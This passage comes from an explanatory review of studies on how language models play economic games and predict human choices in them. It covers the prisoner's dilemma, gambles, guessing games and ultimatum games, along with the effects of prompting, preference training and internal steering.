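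Only 25 of these games are prisoner's dilemmas. In others, cooperating is always better, or the best move depends on what the other player does. The researchers had three small open models play each game 20 times, without inventing any personas, and compared the models' cooperation rates with people's and with the Nash equilibrium.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
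|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | |

Llama matched people's choices better than the Nash equilibrium did, but on average it cooperated 8 percentage points less than people, whereas GPT-4 cooperated more than people. Qwen followed the equilibrium. Mistral didn't closely match either people or the equilibrium. It cooperated mainly when the payoff for mutual cooperation was at least as high as the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, as if it assumed that the other player would cooperate.

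The correlations partly reflect games that are easy to predict. Any player who understands the payoffs will cooperate more when cooperating is always the better move, and equilibrium predictions alone have a correlation of 0.78 with human play. The study doesn't report separate correlations for the prisoner's dilemmas, where human play differs most clearly from the equilibrium.

Llama's resemblance to people also depended on how it was prompted and how its answers were filtered. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked it for a one-letter answer, its cooperation looked almost random. They then let it write out its reasoning, guided it through a comparison of the payoffs, and finally had Qwen reject answers with logical mistakes, so that Llama had to try again. The human-like pattern became clearer with each step. They chose the wording of the guidance and the filter that produced the most cooperation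 in games where cooperating was the only sensible choice. People also cooperate most in those games, so this tuning pushed the models towards human behaviour there, as well as towards the equilibrium.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues then had Llama play 320 games with payoffs that the festival visitors had never faced. The Nash equilibrium implies intermediate rates of cooperation in many of these games, but Llama strongly favoured one move in most of them. The researchers published a plan for testing these forecasts on people before collecting any data. This could be a strong test, because no model can have memorised results that don't exist yet. Until someone runs the experiment, the evidence that Llama can predict human cooperation comes from games for which human results already existed.

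*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a small student project, got very different results with the same versions of Llama and Qwen. Five open models played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, either with one partner throughout or with a partner who changed between rounds, which is closer to a one-shot game. In the human experiment used for comparison, people cooperated in 56.1% of their choices with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners.

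None of the models reproduced this drop. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon's cooperation rate stayed above 87%. Gemma's fell only from 93% to 88%. Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%, nearly the reverse of the human pattern. Like GPT-4's forecasts in the sequential game, the models' play did not reflect how much human cooperation depends on the circumstances.

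Qwen plays as standard game theory predicts in one study but cooperates unconditionally in the other, and Llama cooperates less than people in one and mostly more in the other. The repeated rounds explain some of the difference, since cooperation can be profitable when the same partner returns, but they don't explain why Qwen also always cooperated when its partners changed. The answer format probably matters more. Gao and Raffo told the models to reply with a single letter, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues had found that Llama's choices looked almost random in that format.

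The letters may also have raised the cooperation rates. Gao and Raffo always used B, for blue, to mean cooperate and Y, for yellow, to mean defect. If a model had the kind of letter preference that Sobotka and colleagues found, and favoured B, it would look cooperative even if its choices didn't depend on the other player. Cera Palatsi and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random.

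## Predicting how carefully people calculate

To predict someone's move, a forecaster needs to know what the person wants and how well they will work out how to get it. A second mover who defects after the first mover cooperates may want the extra points or may have misread the payoffs. When people choose between gambles or play the guessing game, they all want much the same thing, money or a prize, so a model's forecasting errors there come mostly from overestimating or underestimating people's skill.

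### Choices between gambles

Suppose one gambling machine always pays $4, and another pays $10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second pays $5 on average, which is its expected value. Someone who wants to earn the most on average should choose it, but many people take the certain $4.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 problems of this kind. The problems came from an existing collection, and at least 15 people had answered each one.

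When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were noisy and correlated at 0.28 with the rule. Reasoning also raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, so the predictions became somewhat more accurate, although they overstated how closely people follow expected value.

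The gap between GPT-4o's correlation of 0.94 and the human 0.48 is partly due to the format of the predictions. GPT-4o's reasoned predictions, like the rule itself, chose one machine outright, while the human data were shares, such as 60% choosing one machine. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for percentages instead, its correlation with the rule was 0.85, still far above the human figure.

The prompt said that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", so the models only had to predict how well people would pursue that goal. That wording may also have led them to calculate expected values. In a further test, the researchers gave GPT-4o a reason to predict less skilled choices by asking about a monkey instead of a person. The correlation between its predictions and the rule fell from about 0.97 to 0.87, and their correlation with actual human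 choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, in which a model sees a choice and infers what the person likes. Someone who takes a bag with one black candy over a bag with a red and a blue one probably likes black candy more than someone who takes it over a bag with only a red one. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and the researchers used the comparisons to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one candy. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, which almost exactly matched the ranking produced by assuming that others choose rationally.

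GPT-4o therefore, like people, tends to assume that others are rational. This assumption has little effect on its predictions about candy, because picking a favourite bag takes no arithmetic, but it leads to wrong predictions when the choice is difficult. The researchers didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the gambles, but they cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people also expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are.

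Newer models' own choices about gambles have moved towards maximizing expected value. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered OpenAI models either a sure number of game tokens or a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 sure tokens, below its expected value of 10, so it was giving up expected value for safety. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.5, which the researchers count as fully risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 remained more cautious. If a model predicts people by working out what it would choose, this trend could lead it to predict even more rational choices, but the researchers didn't ask the models for forecasts.

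### What gambles reveal about fairness games

Unlike a decision in a fairness game, a choice between gambles affects only the person making it, so these results can't show whether a model expects people to be generous or to resent a low offer. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 usually does so because she cares about something more than the money, not because she has miscalculated.

The results are more relevant to players who have to weigh risks. For example, when too many people refuse lower offers, a proposer earns the most from an equal split. A model that overestimates people's skill would predict that nearly all selfish proposers work this out. It would also predict that selfish investors send money exactly when they expect a profit. In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, however, about 29% of investors' decisions were inconsistent with trying to earn the most.

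### Levels of reasoning

In the guessing game, players also have to predict how carefully others calculate. Economists describe such predictions with levels of reasoning. A level-0 player picks a number without thinking about the others. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. If level-0 players average 50 and the target is two-thirds of the average, a player at level *k* chooses

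50 × (2/3)^*k*

This gives 33 at level 1, 22 at level 2, 15 at level 3 and 10 at level 4. A player does best by reasoning one level above the others, and reasoning further can lose. Suppose eight players choose 33 and one chooses 22. A tenth player thinks the others are all at level 3, expects them to choose 15, and chooses 10. The average is 29.6 and the target is 19.7, so the player who chose 22 wins.

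A player's level isn't always clear from their number alone, because people start from different guesses about what others will choose. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) classifies players by the reasons they give. In one example, a level-1 player expects the others to choose 50 to 55 and suggests 35. In another, a level-2 player thinks everybody else will expect a choice of 60 and so choose 40, and therefore suggests two-thirds of 40, about 27. Someone who saw only the choice of 40 might mistake a level-1 response to 60 for a careless guess.

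### Guessing against students and game theorists

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play 16 versions of the guessing game that researchers had already run with people. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of players and a description of the opponents, such as first-year economics students, audiences at game theory conferences or people feeling angry. Each model played each version 50 times and explained its choices.

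The table shows average guesses in four of the versions, each with about 18 players. The winning number is the human average multiplied by the target fraction.

| | Mixed students, target 1/2 | Mixed students, target 2/3 | Economics students, target 2/3 | Game theory audience, target 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| **Winning number** | **13.5** | **24.5** | **19.5** | **12.7** |
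| GPT-4o | 16.9 | 21.2 | 23.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.7 | 18.0 | 22.6 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 17.8 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.4 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1 | 35.7 | 41.8 | 37.8 |

All the models except Llama guessed lower than people did in every column. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that these models overestimate their opponents' sophistication. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that models often play "too smart" and lose.

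A good player should guess lower than the average person, because the target is only a fraction of the average. Compared with the winning number, the four models consistently guessed too low in only some of the games. They guessed well below it against game theorists, as if they expected experts to play almost exactly the textbook strategy, and they also guessed too low against mixed students when the target was two-thirds of the average. But three of the four guessed too high against economics students, and two did so against mixed students when the target was half. In the three student groups, the four models' average guesses were closer to the winning number than the students' own average in 11 of 12 comparisons.

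The models never faced real opponents, so nobody observed them losing. Their guesses also varied widely around the averages. Gemini's guesses against mixed students averaged 13.4 when the target was half, almost exactly the winning number, but the standard deviation was 19.5, so many guesses were far off.

The models mostly adjusted their guesses sensibly to the description of their opponents, but some adjustments relied on stereotypes. When the opponents were sad, GPT-4o raised its average guess from 22 to 31, almost as much as when they were angry. In the human experiment, anger made people choose higher numbers, but sadness made little difference.

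The prompt makes it hard to tell what the models expected of others. It described each model as belonging to the same group as its opponents and having the same skills, so the model's guess was partly a simulation of how someone in that role would play. In one run, Claude played someone with a low score on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people question their first intuition. Claude wrote that it didn't want to overthink the problem and chose 35.

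The two-player versions raise another doubt, because the lower number always wins when the target is two-thirds of the average. If one player chooses 0 and the other 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, which is closer to 0. A player who chooses 0 therefore never loses. The models' average guesses in this game ranged from 10 to 46. In an earlier experiment, 10% of students and 37% of professionals at conferences on decision-making chose 0.

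A guess above zero in this game is a miscalculation, regardless of what the model expects its opponent to do. Some low guesses in the larger games may have come from remembering the textbook answer, 0, rather than from predicting the other players' guesses, since Gemini mentioned the Nash equilibrium in about a third of its explanations.

### Models that reason less deeply than people

A less familiar game produced the opposite result. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 is the level-0 choice, 19 is level 1, 18 is level 2, and so on.

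In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), Gao, Burtch and colleagues had eight models play this game 1,000 times each in early 2024. All except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20, while a typical person asks for 17. The best request for someone who expects the other player to ask for 17 is 16, which would earn 36, but the models' usual requests would earn only 19 or 20.

A player who asks for 19 instead of 20 gives up one shekel for a chance to win 20. This pays on average if the other player asks for 20 more than 5% of the time. Asking for 17 gives up three shekels, so it pays more than asking for 20 only if the other player asks for 18 more than 15% of the time. A model that chooses 20 may predict that people rarely do the same, which would be odd given its own choice, or it may not be weighing the probabilities at all.

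The second explanation is more likely for the strongest models in the study. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answers in two variants of the game with different payoffs, although one variant changed how people played. Gao and colleagues also found that the models could recite the rules of classic games of this type but not those of the 11–20 game. The models' apparently deeper reasoning in the guessing game may therefore come partly from memory.

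Teo also found shallow guesses in the guessing game. Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes each guessed mostly one or two numbers, while people chose many different numbers. Guesses generally fell as the models got larger, but the largest model chose 44.4 at every temperature, well above the human average of 36.7. Two-thirds of two-thirds of 100 is 44.4, so the model may have taken two steps of reasoning from the top of the range instead of one or two from the middle. Its higher guess therefore may not mean that it stopped reasoning earlier than people do.

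Teo argues that a model recognises the type of game and retrieves a level it learned in training, rather than working out a level for each game. The models' behaviour over several rounds supports this. People's contributions to a common pot fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The largest model kept contributing even in a round that was identified in the prompt as the last. All of this evidence comes from a single family of models from 2024.

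### Evidence against a fixed level

Newer models can adjust how deeply they reason when they know whom they are playing. Zhang and Sarkar told four models from 2026 their opponent's reasoning level, from 0 to 9. In a modified 11–20 game, three of the models chose the exact best response in about 90% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 49% but was within one level in 99%, because it usually stopped one step short against deeper opponents.

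The models did worse when they had to infer the level from 30 past moves. Even with the clearest data, their accuracy ranged from over 80% in the modified 11–20 game to under 3% in a bargaining game. When the opponent wasn't reasoning strategically at all, the models often predicted its move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far in choosing their own. Alekseenko and colleagues describe a similar error, but in forecasting the opponent's move rather than in responding to it.

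Results also differ on how well models adapt in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where a player can win only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play against two simple programs. The models beat one program by more than people did, but lost to the other by 6.4 wins on average, while people beat it by the same margin. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worst, losing by 20.

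Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* that stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, won more often than people against a wider range of programs in games of 300 rounds. They then used an automated system to search for short programs that reproduced the players' choices. The program that best described Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits than the one that best described people. A fixed level of reasoning can't explain these wins. But the opponents were programs that followed stable rules, so the results don't show that the models could predict people equally well.

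### Too rational and too kind

GPT-4o predicted that people would calculate almost perfectly when choosing between gambles, while GPT-4 overestimated how much money they would give away and predicted that they would cooperate even with defectors. These errors are compatible, because a rational person need not be selfish and can be very good at working out how to help others.

The sequential prisoner's dilemma that Bauer and colleagues used illustrates the difference. Suppose the first mover cooperates, and the second mover gives the first mover's points a weight of *ρ*. Cooperating is then worth 30 to the second mover, and defecting is worth 50 − 45*ρ*. The table shows how often a group of such second movers would cooperate if they always chose the option they valued more, and how often they would if they chose it only 65% of the time.

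| Weight on the other's points | Value of defecting | Cooperation with perfect skill | Cooperation with 65% skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 32 | 0% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 100% | 65% |

In this invented example, a forecaster who overestimates people's skill at pursuing their goals predicts behaviour that is too uniform. Whether the predicted behaviour is kind or selfish depends on the goal the forecaster attributes to them. A model that slightly overestimates people's generosity and treats them as acting on it without error would predict far too much cooperation.

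The difference in prompts fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues told the models that people wanted dollars, and the models predicted that they would pursue dollars efficiently. Capraro and colleagues left the dictators' goals open, and GPT-4 predicted too much generosity. The monkey test also shows that GPT-4o can change how much skill it expects even when the goal stays the same.

Teo's experiments on models' own play provide indirect support. Qwen models trained to follow instructions initially contributed more to the common pot than versions without this training. Larger models contributed less in later rounds, though their opening contributions were no lower. Generosity was therefore linked to instruction training, and strategic calculation to model size.

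Separating goals from skill also explains why, in one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), which reviews this study and 14 others, proposes instead that models retrieve the textbook solution to a familiar game, while people depart from it because their ability to calculate is limited. That theory can explain why models choose low numbers in the guessing game, but not why GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did, since the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

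### Where this explanation fails

Some models predict that people will be selfish as well as skilled. GPT-5 mini's stated reason for its very low ultimatum offers was that a rational responder would accept anything above zero. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do. Teo's review also includes a study by Kitadai and colleagues in which models with stronger reasoning produced ultimatum results closer to the selfish solution than to human behaviour. So only some models, in some games, predict that people will be "flawless pursuers of generous goals", and a forecaster can't assume that a new model will do the same.

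The assumption that people calculate perfectly doesn't always hold either. GPT-4 predicted that dictators would choose more generously when the alternative was called "stealing", even though the payoffs were the same. Someone who calculated perfectly and cared only about how the money was divided would ignore the word. GPT-4 also predicted a wide spread of gifts, whereas perfect calculation and a shared goal would produce uniform behaviour.

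If both goals and skill can differ between models and games, the explanation can fit almost any result after the fact. Models may also be responding to how a problem looks. Choices between gambles resemble textbook math exercises, where the right answer is the highest expected value, and a dictator game resembles a moral question, where the right answer is to share.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking the same model about both kinds of decision in one game. In a trust game, they could ask how much trustees will return, which depends mainly on goals. They could then tell the model the actual rate of return, state that investors want only money, and ask how many investors will send the most profitable amount. If the model still overestimated that number when the prompt read like an everyday story, it would be overestimating people's skill and not just reacting to a prompt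 that looks like a mathematics problem.

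## Why the predictions err, and what corrects them

A model's predictions about people can be wrong for several reasons. Its training text may portray people too favorably, and preference training may reward favorable judgments of them. Step-by-step reasoning may lead it to work out what people should do instead of what they do. It may also predict that others will act as it would.

### Text that flatters people

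Liu and colleagues suggest that models overestimate people's skill partly because the models learn from books, news articles and blog posts, where editing has removed much of the error and bad logic in how people really think. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, offer a similar explanation for kindness, that most human writing has a cooperative tone.

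Both explanations are conjectures. To test them, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different text, such as edited articles and their first drafts, and neither study did this. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have some indirect evidence. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 leaned towards cooperation even before its developer trained it to follow instructions, so the tendency probably came from the text. But this evidence concerns the model's own moves in a game whose options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", not its predictions of other players.

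In repeated games, models trained only on text predict people much better than their preference-trained versions do. This suggests that flattering text is not the main cause of the errors. If it were, the text-only models should also predict people poorly, and further training should make little difference.

### Preference training

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) made the most direct comparison of models before and after this training in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared 120 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that its developer trained further on instructions and preferences. They gave both versions the rules of a game and the moves so far, then recorded the probability that each assigned to "accept" or "reject" as the next word. The version whose probabilities correlated more strongly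 with people's decisions won the comparison. The table leaves out pairs in which neither version predicted people well or either one rarely gave a usable answer.

| Decisions to predict | Base model wins | Trained version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
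| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won about ten times as many comparisons as the trained versions in the repeated games, but lost in the one-shot games and the lotteries. The same reversal appeared within single games. The trained versions won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but the base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage, because they still won about five times as often when both versions received identical text. Explicitly asking the trained versions to predict what a human would do didn't help them.

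Shapira and colleagues explain the losses with a standard formula for preference training. Let *π*₀(*x*) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer *x*, and *r*(*x*) the reward for that answer. The trained model's probability is then

*π*(*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*)

where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its starting point. In an invented example, a base model expects 60% of people to forgive a betrayal and 40% to retaliate. If answers about forgiveness earn one more point of reward and *β* is 0.5, the odds of forgiveness rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the trained model expects 92% of people to forgive. The example assumes that raters reward kind predictions as well as kind behaviour. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this assumption.

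Their results don't support blaming preference training for errors in one-shot anonymous games. The trained versions did better in those games, including in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, by 57 to 14. But the study measured correlation, which a constant error doesn't affect, so it can't show whether the training makes models expect too much kindness. The best before-and-after evidence on the level of kindness is Teo's finding that instruction-trained Qwen models initially contributed more to a common pot, but this concerns the models' own play rather than their predictions of others.

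Training also moved predictions closer to the Nash equilibrium. Across the one-shot games, the average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.28 for the base models' predictions, 0.41 for the trained models' predictions and 0.62 for people's choices. In a prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium is to defect, so moving closer to it would mean expecting less cooperation. Shapira and colleagues describe both fair behaviour and equilibrium play as "normative", but a model that expects more of one may expect less of the other. Their comparison also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the instruction training that usually comes with it.

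### Step-by-step reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by asking each model to predict the choices between gambles both with and without a chain-of-thought. The table compares the models' predictions with people's choices and with the rule that always picks the higher expected value. The first figure in each cell is for direct answers and the second for answers after reasoning.

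| Model | Correlation with people | Correlation with the rule | Squared error against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38, 0.46 | 0.18, 0.57 | 0.128, 0.197 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53, 0.62 | 0.34, 0.80 | 0.114, 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.93 | 0.137, 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48, 0.61 | 0.28, 0.94 | 0.199, 0.164 |

Reasoning improved every model's correlation with people but increased the squared error for all except GPT-4o. In a check on 1,000 problems, the models gave the same answer every time they reasoned about a given problem, which amounts to predicting that everyone will choose the same gamble. If 60% of people choose it, that prediction has a squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 50% has an error of 0.01. The other three models' direct answers varied, so averaging them gave a forecast between the extremes. Liu and colleagues took only one direct answer per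 problem from GPT-4o, which probably explains why its error fell with reasoning. Reasoning helps a model pick the more popular gamble, but the resulting forecasts don't show how much people disagree.

The models did not predict people accurately without reasoning either. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers, and the best fit was a theory in which it sometimes weighs the odds correctly and sometimes ignores them completely. With reasoning, the models use a better method but apply it too uniformly.

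*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' own choices between gambles. Reasoning models chose almost as a perfect calculator would, and a simple formula predicted their choices nearly perfectly. Conversational models were about as inconsistent as people.

### Expecting others to act alike

GPT-4 may have overestimated people's kindness in the sequential prisoner's dilemma because it projected its own moves onto them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) provide better data for checking this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They had GPT-4o play simplified versions of three games, with six sets of payoffs each, and asked it in the same prompt what the other participant would do. The human figures come from 112 people who had played the same games in an earlier experiment.

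| Move | People did | People expected | GPT-4o did | GPT-4o expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first mover | 30% | 33% | 97% | 53% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 28% | 98% | 67% |
| Cooperate after defection | 6% | 11% | 2% | 33% |
| Invest in the trust game | 44% | 42% | 97% | 59% |
| Return money as trustee | 33% | 28% | 95% | 64% |
| Offer an equal split | 51% | 50% | 96% | 61% |
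| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 83% | 92% | 63% |

A model that fully projected would expect others to do what it did. In five of the seven rows, GPT-4o's forecast lies between its own behaviour and people's, which could be partial projection. The other two rows don't fit that explanation. After a defection, both GPT-4o and people almost never cooperated, but GPT-4o expected a third of people to. It also expected far fewer people to accept an unequal split than its own behaviour or theirs would suggest. All seven average forecasts are between 33% and 67%, so GPT-4o may simply have been unsure and stayed near even odds.

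In the ultimatum game, this uncertainty can lead a proposer to choose the less profitable split. In the most unequal version, the proposer could take 85 points and leave 15, or split 100 points evenly, and a refusal left each player with 10. GPT-4o expected 36% of responders to accept the unequal split. A selfish proposer who believed this would expect 0.36 × 85 + 0.64 × 10 = 37 points from it, and would choose the safe 50. But 81% of people accepted, so the unequal split would have earned about 71 points on average. Between the next most unequal version and this one, GPT-4o's own acceptance rate fell from 96% to 54%, and its forecast for others fell from 61% to 36%. This is the best sign of projection in these data, though the harsher offer could have lowered both separately.

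OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in these games and mostly predicted little cooperation from others. This also fits projection, but the results would be identical if the models worked out the best selfish move and predicted that everyone else would do the same.

To isolate projection, researchers have to change a model's choice and see whether its forecast changes. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, did this with everyday dilemmas, such as whether students should write a term paper alone or in a group. They told four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which option they had chosen, then asked what share of the public would agree. Claude estimated that 60% of people would work alone when told it had chosen that option, and 40% when told it had chosen the group. GPT-4's estimate for this dilemma hardly changed.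 Each model showed the effect in three of the four dilemmas, though usually less strongly than people do.

These results show that an assigned choice can influence a forecast, but none of the dilemmas was an economic game. Part of the effect may be reasonable, since one student's choice is some evidence, though weak, of what others would choose. The same method would work in the dictator game, where researchers could tell a model that it had given nothing, half or everything and then ask how much other people give.

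### Inside the models

Two studies from 2026 looked for the internal source of kind behaviour. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four open models play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt told each model to maximise its own payoff and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. When the models had to answer with one word, the three larger ones, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, still cooperated in every round, while Llama 3 8B almost always defected.

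Language models process text through a stack of layers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a technique called the logit lens to estimate, after each layer, what a model would answer if it stopped there. Llama 3 8B favoured "Defect" for the first 24 of its 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end, before the last layer cut it to 39%. The two largest models showed the same late rise, to 97%, but ended at 82% and 59%.

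Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's own results contradict their claim that the size of the final cut matches how each model plays after reasoning step by step. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the smallest cut, which by their argument should make it the most cooperative, but it defected in almost every round after reasoning this way.

The evidence that the tendency can be controlled is stronger. By fixing one component of the internal activity at a single layer, the researchers could set the smaller Llama model's probability of cooperating anywhere from zero to about 92%. The tendency also depended on wording. When they renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52% among the larger models but rose from 2% to 72% of rounds in Llama 3 8B. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the late rise reached 99% and no final cut followed. Instruction training therefore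 seems to have restrained the tendency rather than created it, though the base comparison used an earlier, less controlled set of prompts.

In the second study, Zhang and colleagues changed a small Llama model's ultimatum offers by altering its internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They selected the 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total, that differed most when the prompt told the model to be generous or selfish. They then sorted some of these by whether they were more active in quick, associative tasks or in tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

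Zhang and colleagues next ran the dictator game with the generous prompt, but replaced some features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the features linked to reasoning cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing those linked to quick tasks cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the unsorted features cut it by 0.6 points. Pushing the model more strongly towards the generous pattern raised its average investment in the trust game from 16.4% to 43.2% of its money, and pushing it the other way lowered the average to 2.8%. The same changes hardly affected its answers to three reasoning puzzles.

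Neither study asked a model what another player would do, so both concern only the models' own choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could identify the opponent's past play from the model's internal activity, but this shows only that the model had encoded the history. The trust game result is still a reason to be careful about inferring beliefs from moves, because a change derived from the dictator game more than doubled the investment.

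### Personas built from survey data

Models tend to give nearly the same answer every time they role-play a person, so one remedy is to describe a different person each time. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, took descriptions from a survey of 1,000 Americans that measured 21 traits, including altruism, patience and dislike of inequality, with real money at stake. They gave each of 1,000 simulated players one respondent's scores, age and gender, and had the players divide 100 coins in the ultimatum game. A shorter version of the descriptions used only six traits.

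The table gives the Wasserstein distance, in hundredths, between the simulated and human results, first without personas and then with the better of the two persona versions. The distances measure different things for the two roles, so only the reductions can be compared between roles.

| Model | Responder, before and after | Reduction | Proposer, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
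| GPT-4o | 0.289, 0.090 | 69% | 1.13, 0.923 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.332, 0.141 | 58% | 1.25, 1.08 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.227, 0.082 | 64% | 1.49, 1.00 | 33% |

Without personas, the simulated responders accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. With personas, acceptance rose more gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. Personas improved the simulated proposers less. Kitadai and colleagues suggest this is because a proposer has to anticipate the responder's reaction, which a list of the proposer's own traits doesn't describe. Someone deciding what to offer could therefore simulate a crowd of responders and calculate the most profitable offer from their answers, instead of copying the simulated proposers.

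The traits and the ultimatum results came from different groups of people, so the study can't show that the right individuals rejected low offers. Choosing the better version after seeing the results also makes the gains look slightly larger. The descriptions contain no ultimatum data, so researchers could use them unchanged in another game, but Kitadai and colleagues tested them only in the ultimatum game.

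### Reasoning about the other player's mind

A prompt can also tell a model to use theory of mind, which means considering what the other player believes, wants and intends. Yadav, Lan and colleagues tested such prompts in 2,700 ultimatum games between copies of six models (*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, 2025). They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. The player then answered directly, reasoned step by step, or reasoned about its own mind, the other player's mind, or both. If the responder refused an offer, the pair could try again for up to five rounds.

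Yadav and colleagues measured how far each move was from a benchmark, the move they expected of a person with the assigned character. Thinking about the other player's mind reduced the proposers' average deviation by 0.16 compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, probably about 16 cents of the $10 at stake. But answering without any written reasoning reduced it by 0.14, so considering the other player added very little. The benefit was clearer when responders accepted offers. Reasoning about both minds brought the accepted shares 0.25 closer to the benchmark than step-by-step reasoning did, while answering directly moved them 0.26 further away. But rejections matched the benchmark best when responders used ordinary step-by-step reasoning or reasoned about only one mind.

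These gains are weak evidence of better predictions. Most of the reasoning methods' effects disappeared when Yadav and colleagues redid the analysis to account for similarities between related games. Their benchmarks are also rules of thumb based on earlier research, not the choices of a human comparison group. For example, the researchers assumed that a fair responder would settle for exactly half, although most people accept 40%. A model could move closer to that benchmark while getting worse at predicting which offers people accept.

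The greedy proposers ended up with 60% to 64% of the money, below the benchmark of at least 70%. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training for cooperative behaviour kept them from taking more, but they didn't test any base models. They also didn't try the prompts in another game.

### Training on human choices

Researchers can also train a model on people's choices instead of describing people to it. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025) trained a Llama model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The paper reports that the resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people who weren't in the training data better than existing psychological models did, and that it also predicted choices in tasks it hadn't seen.

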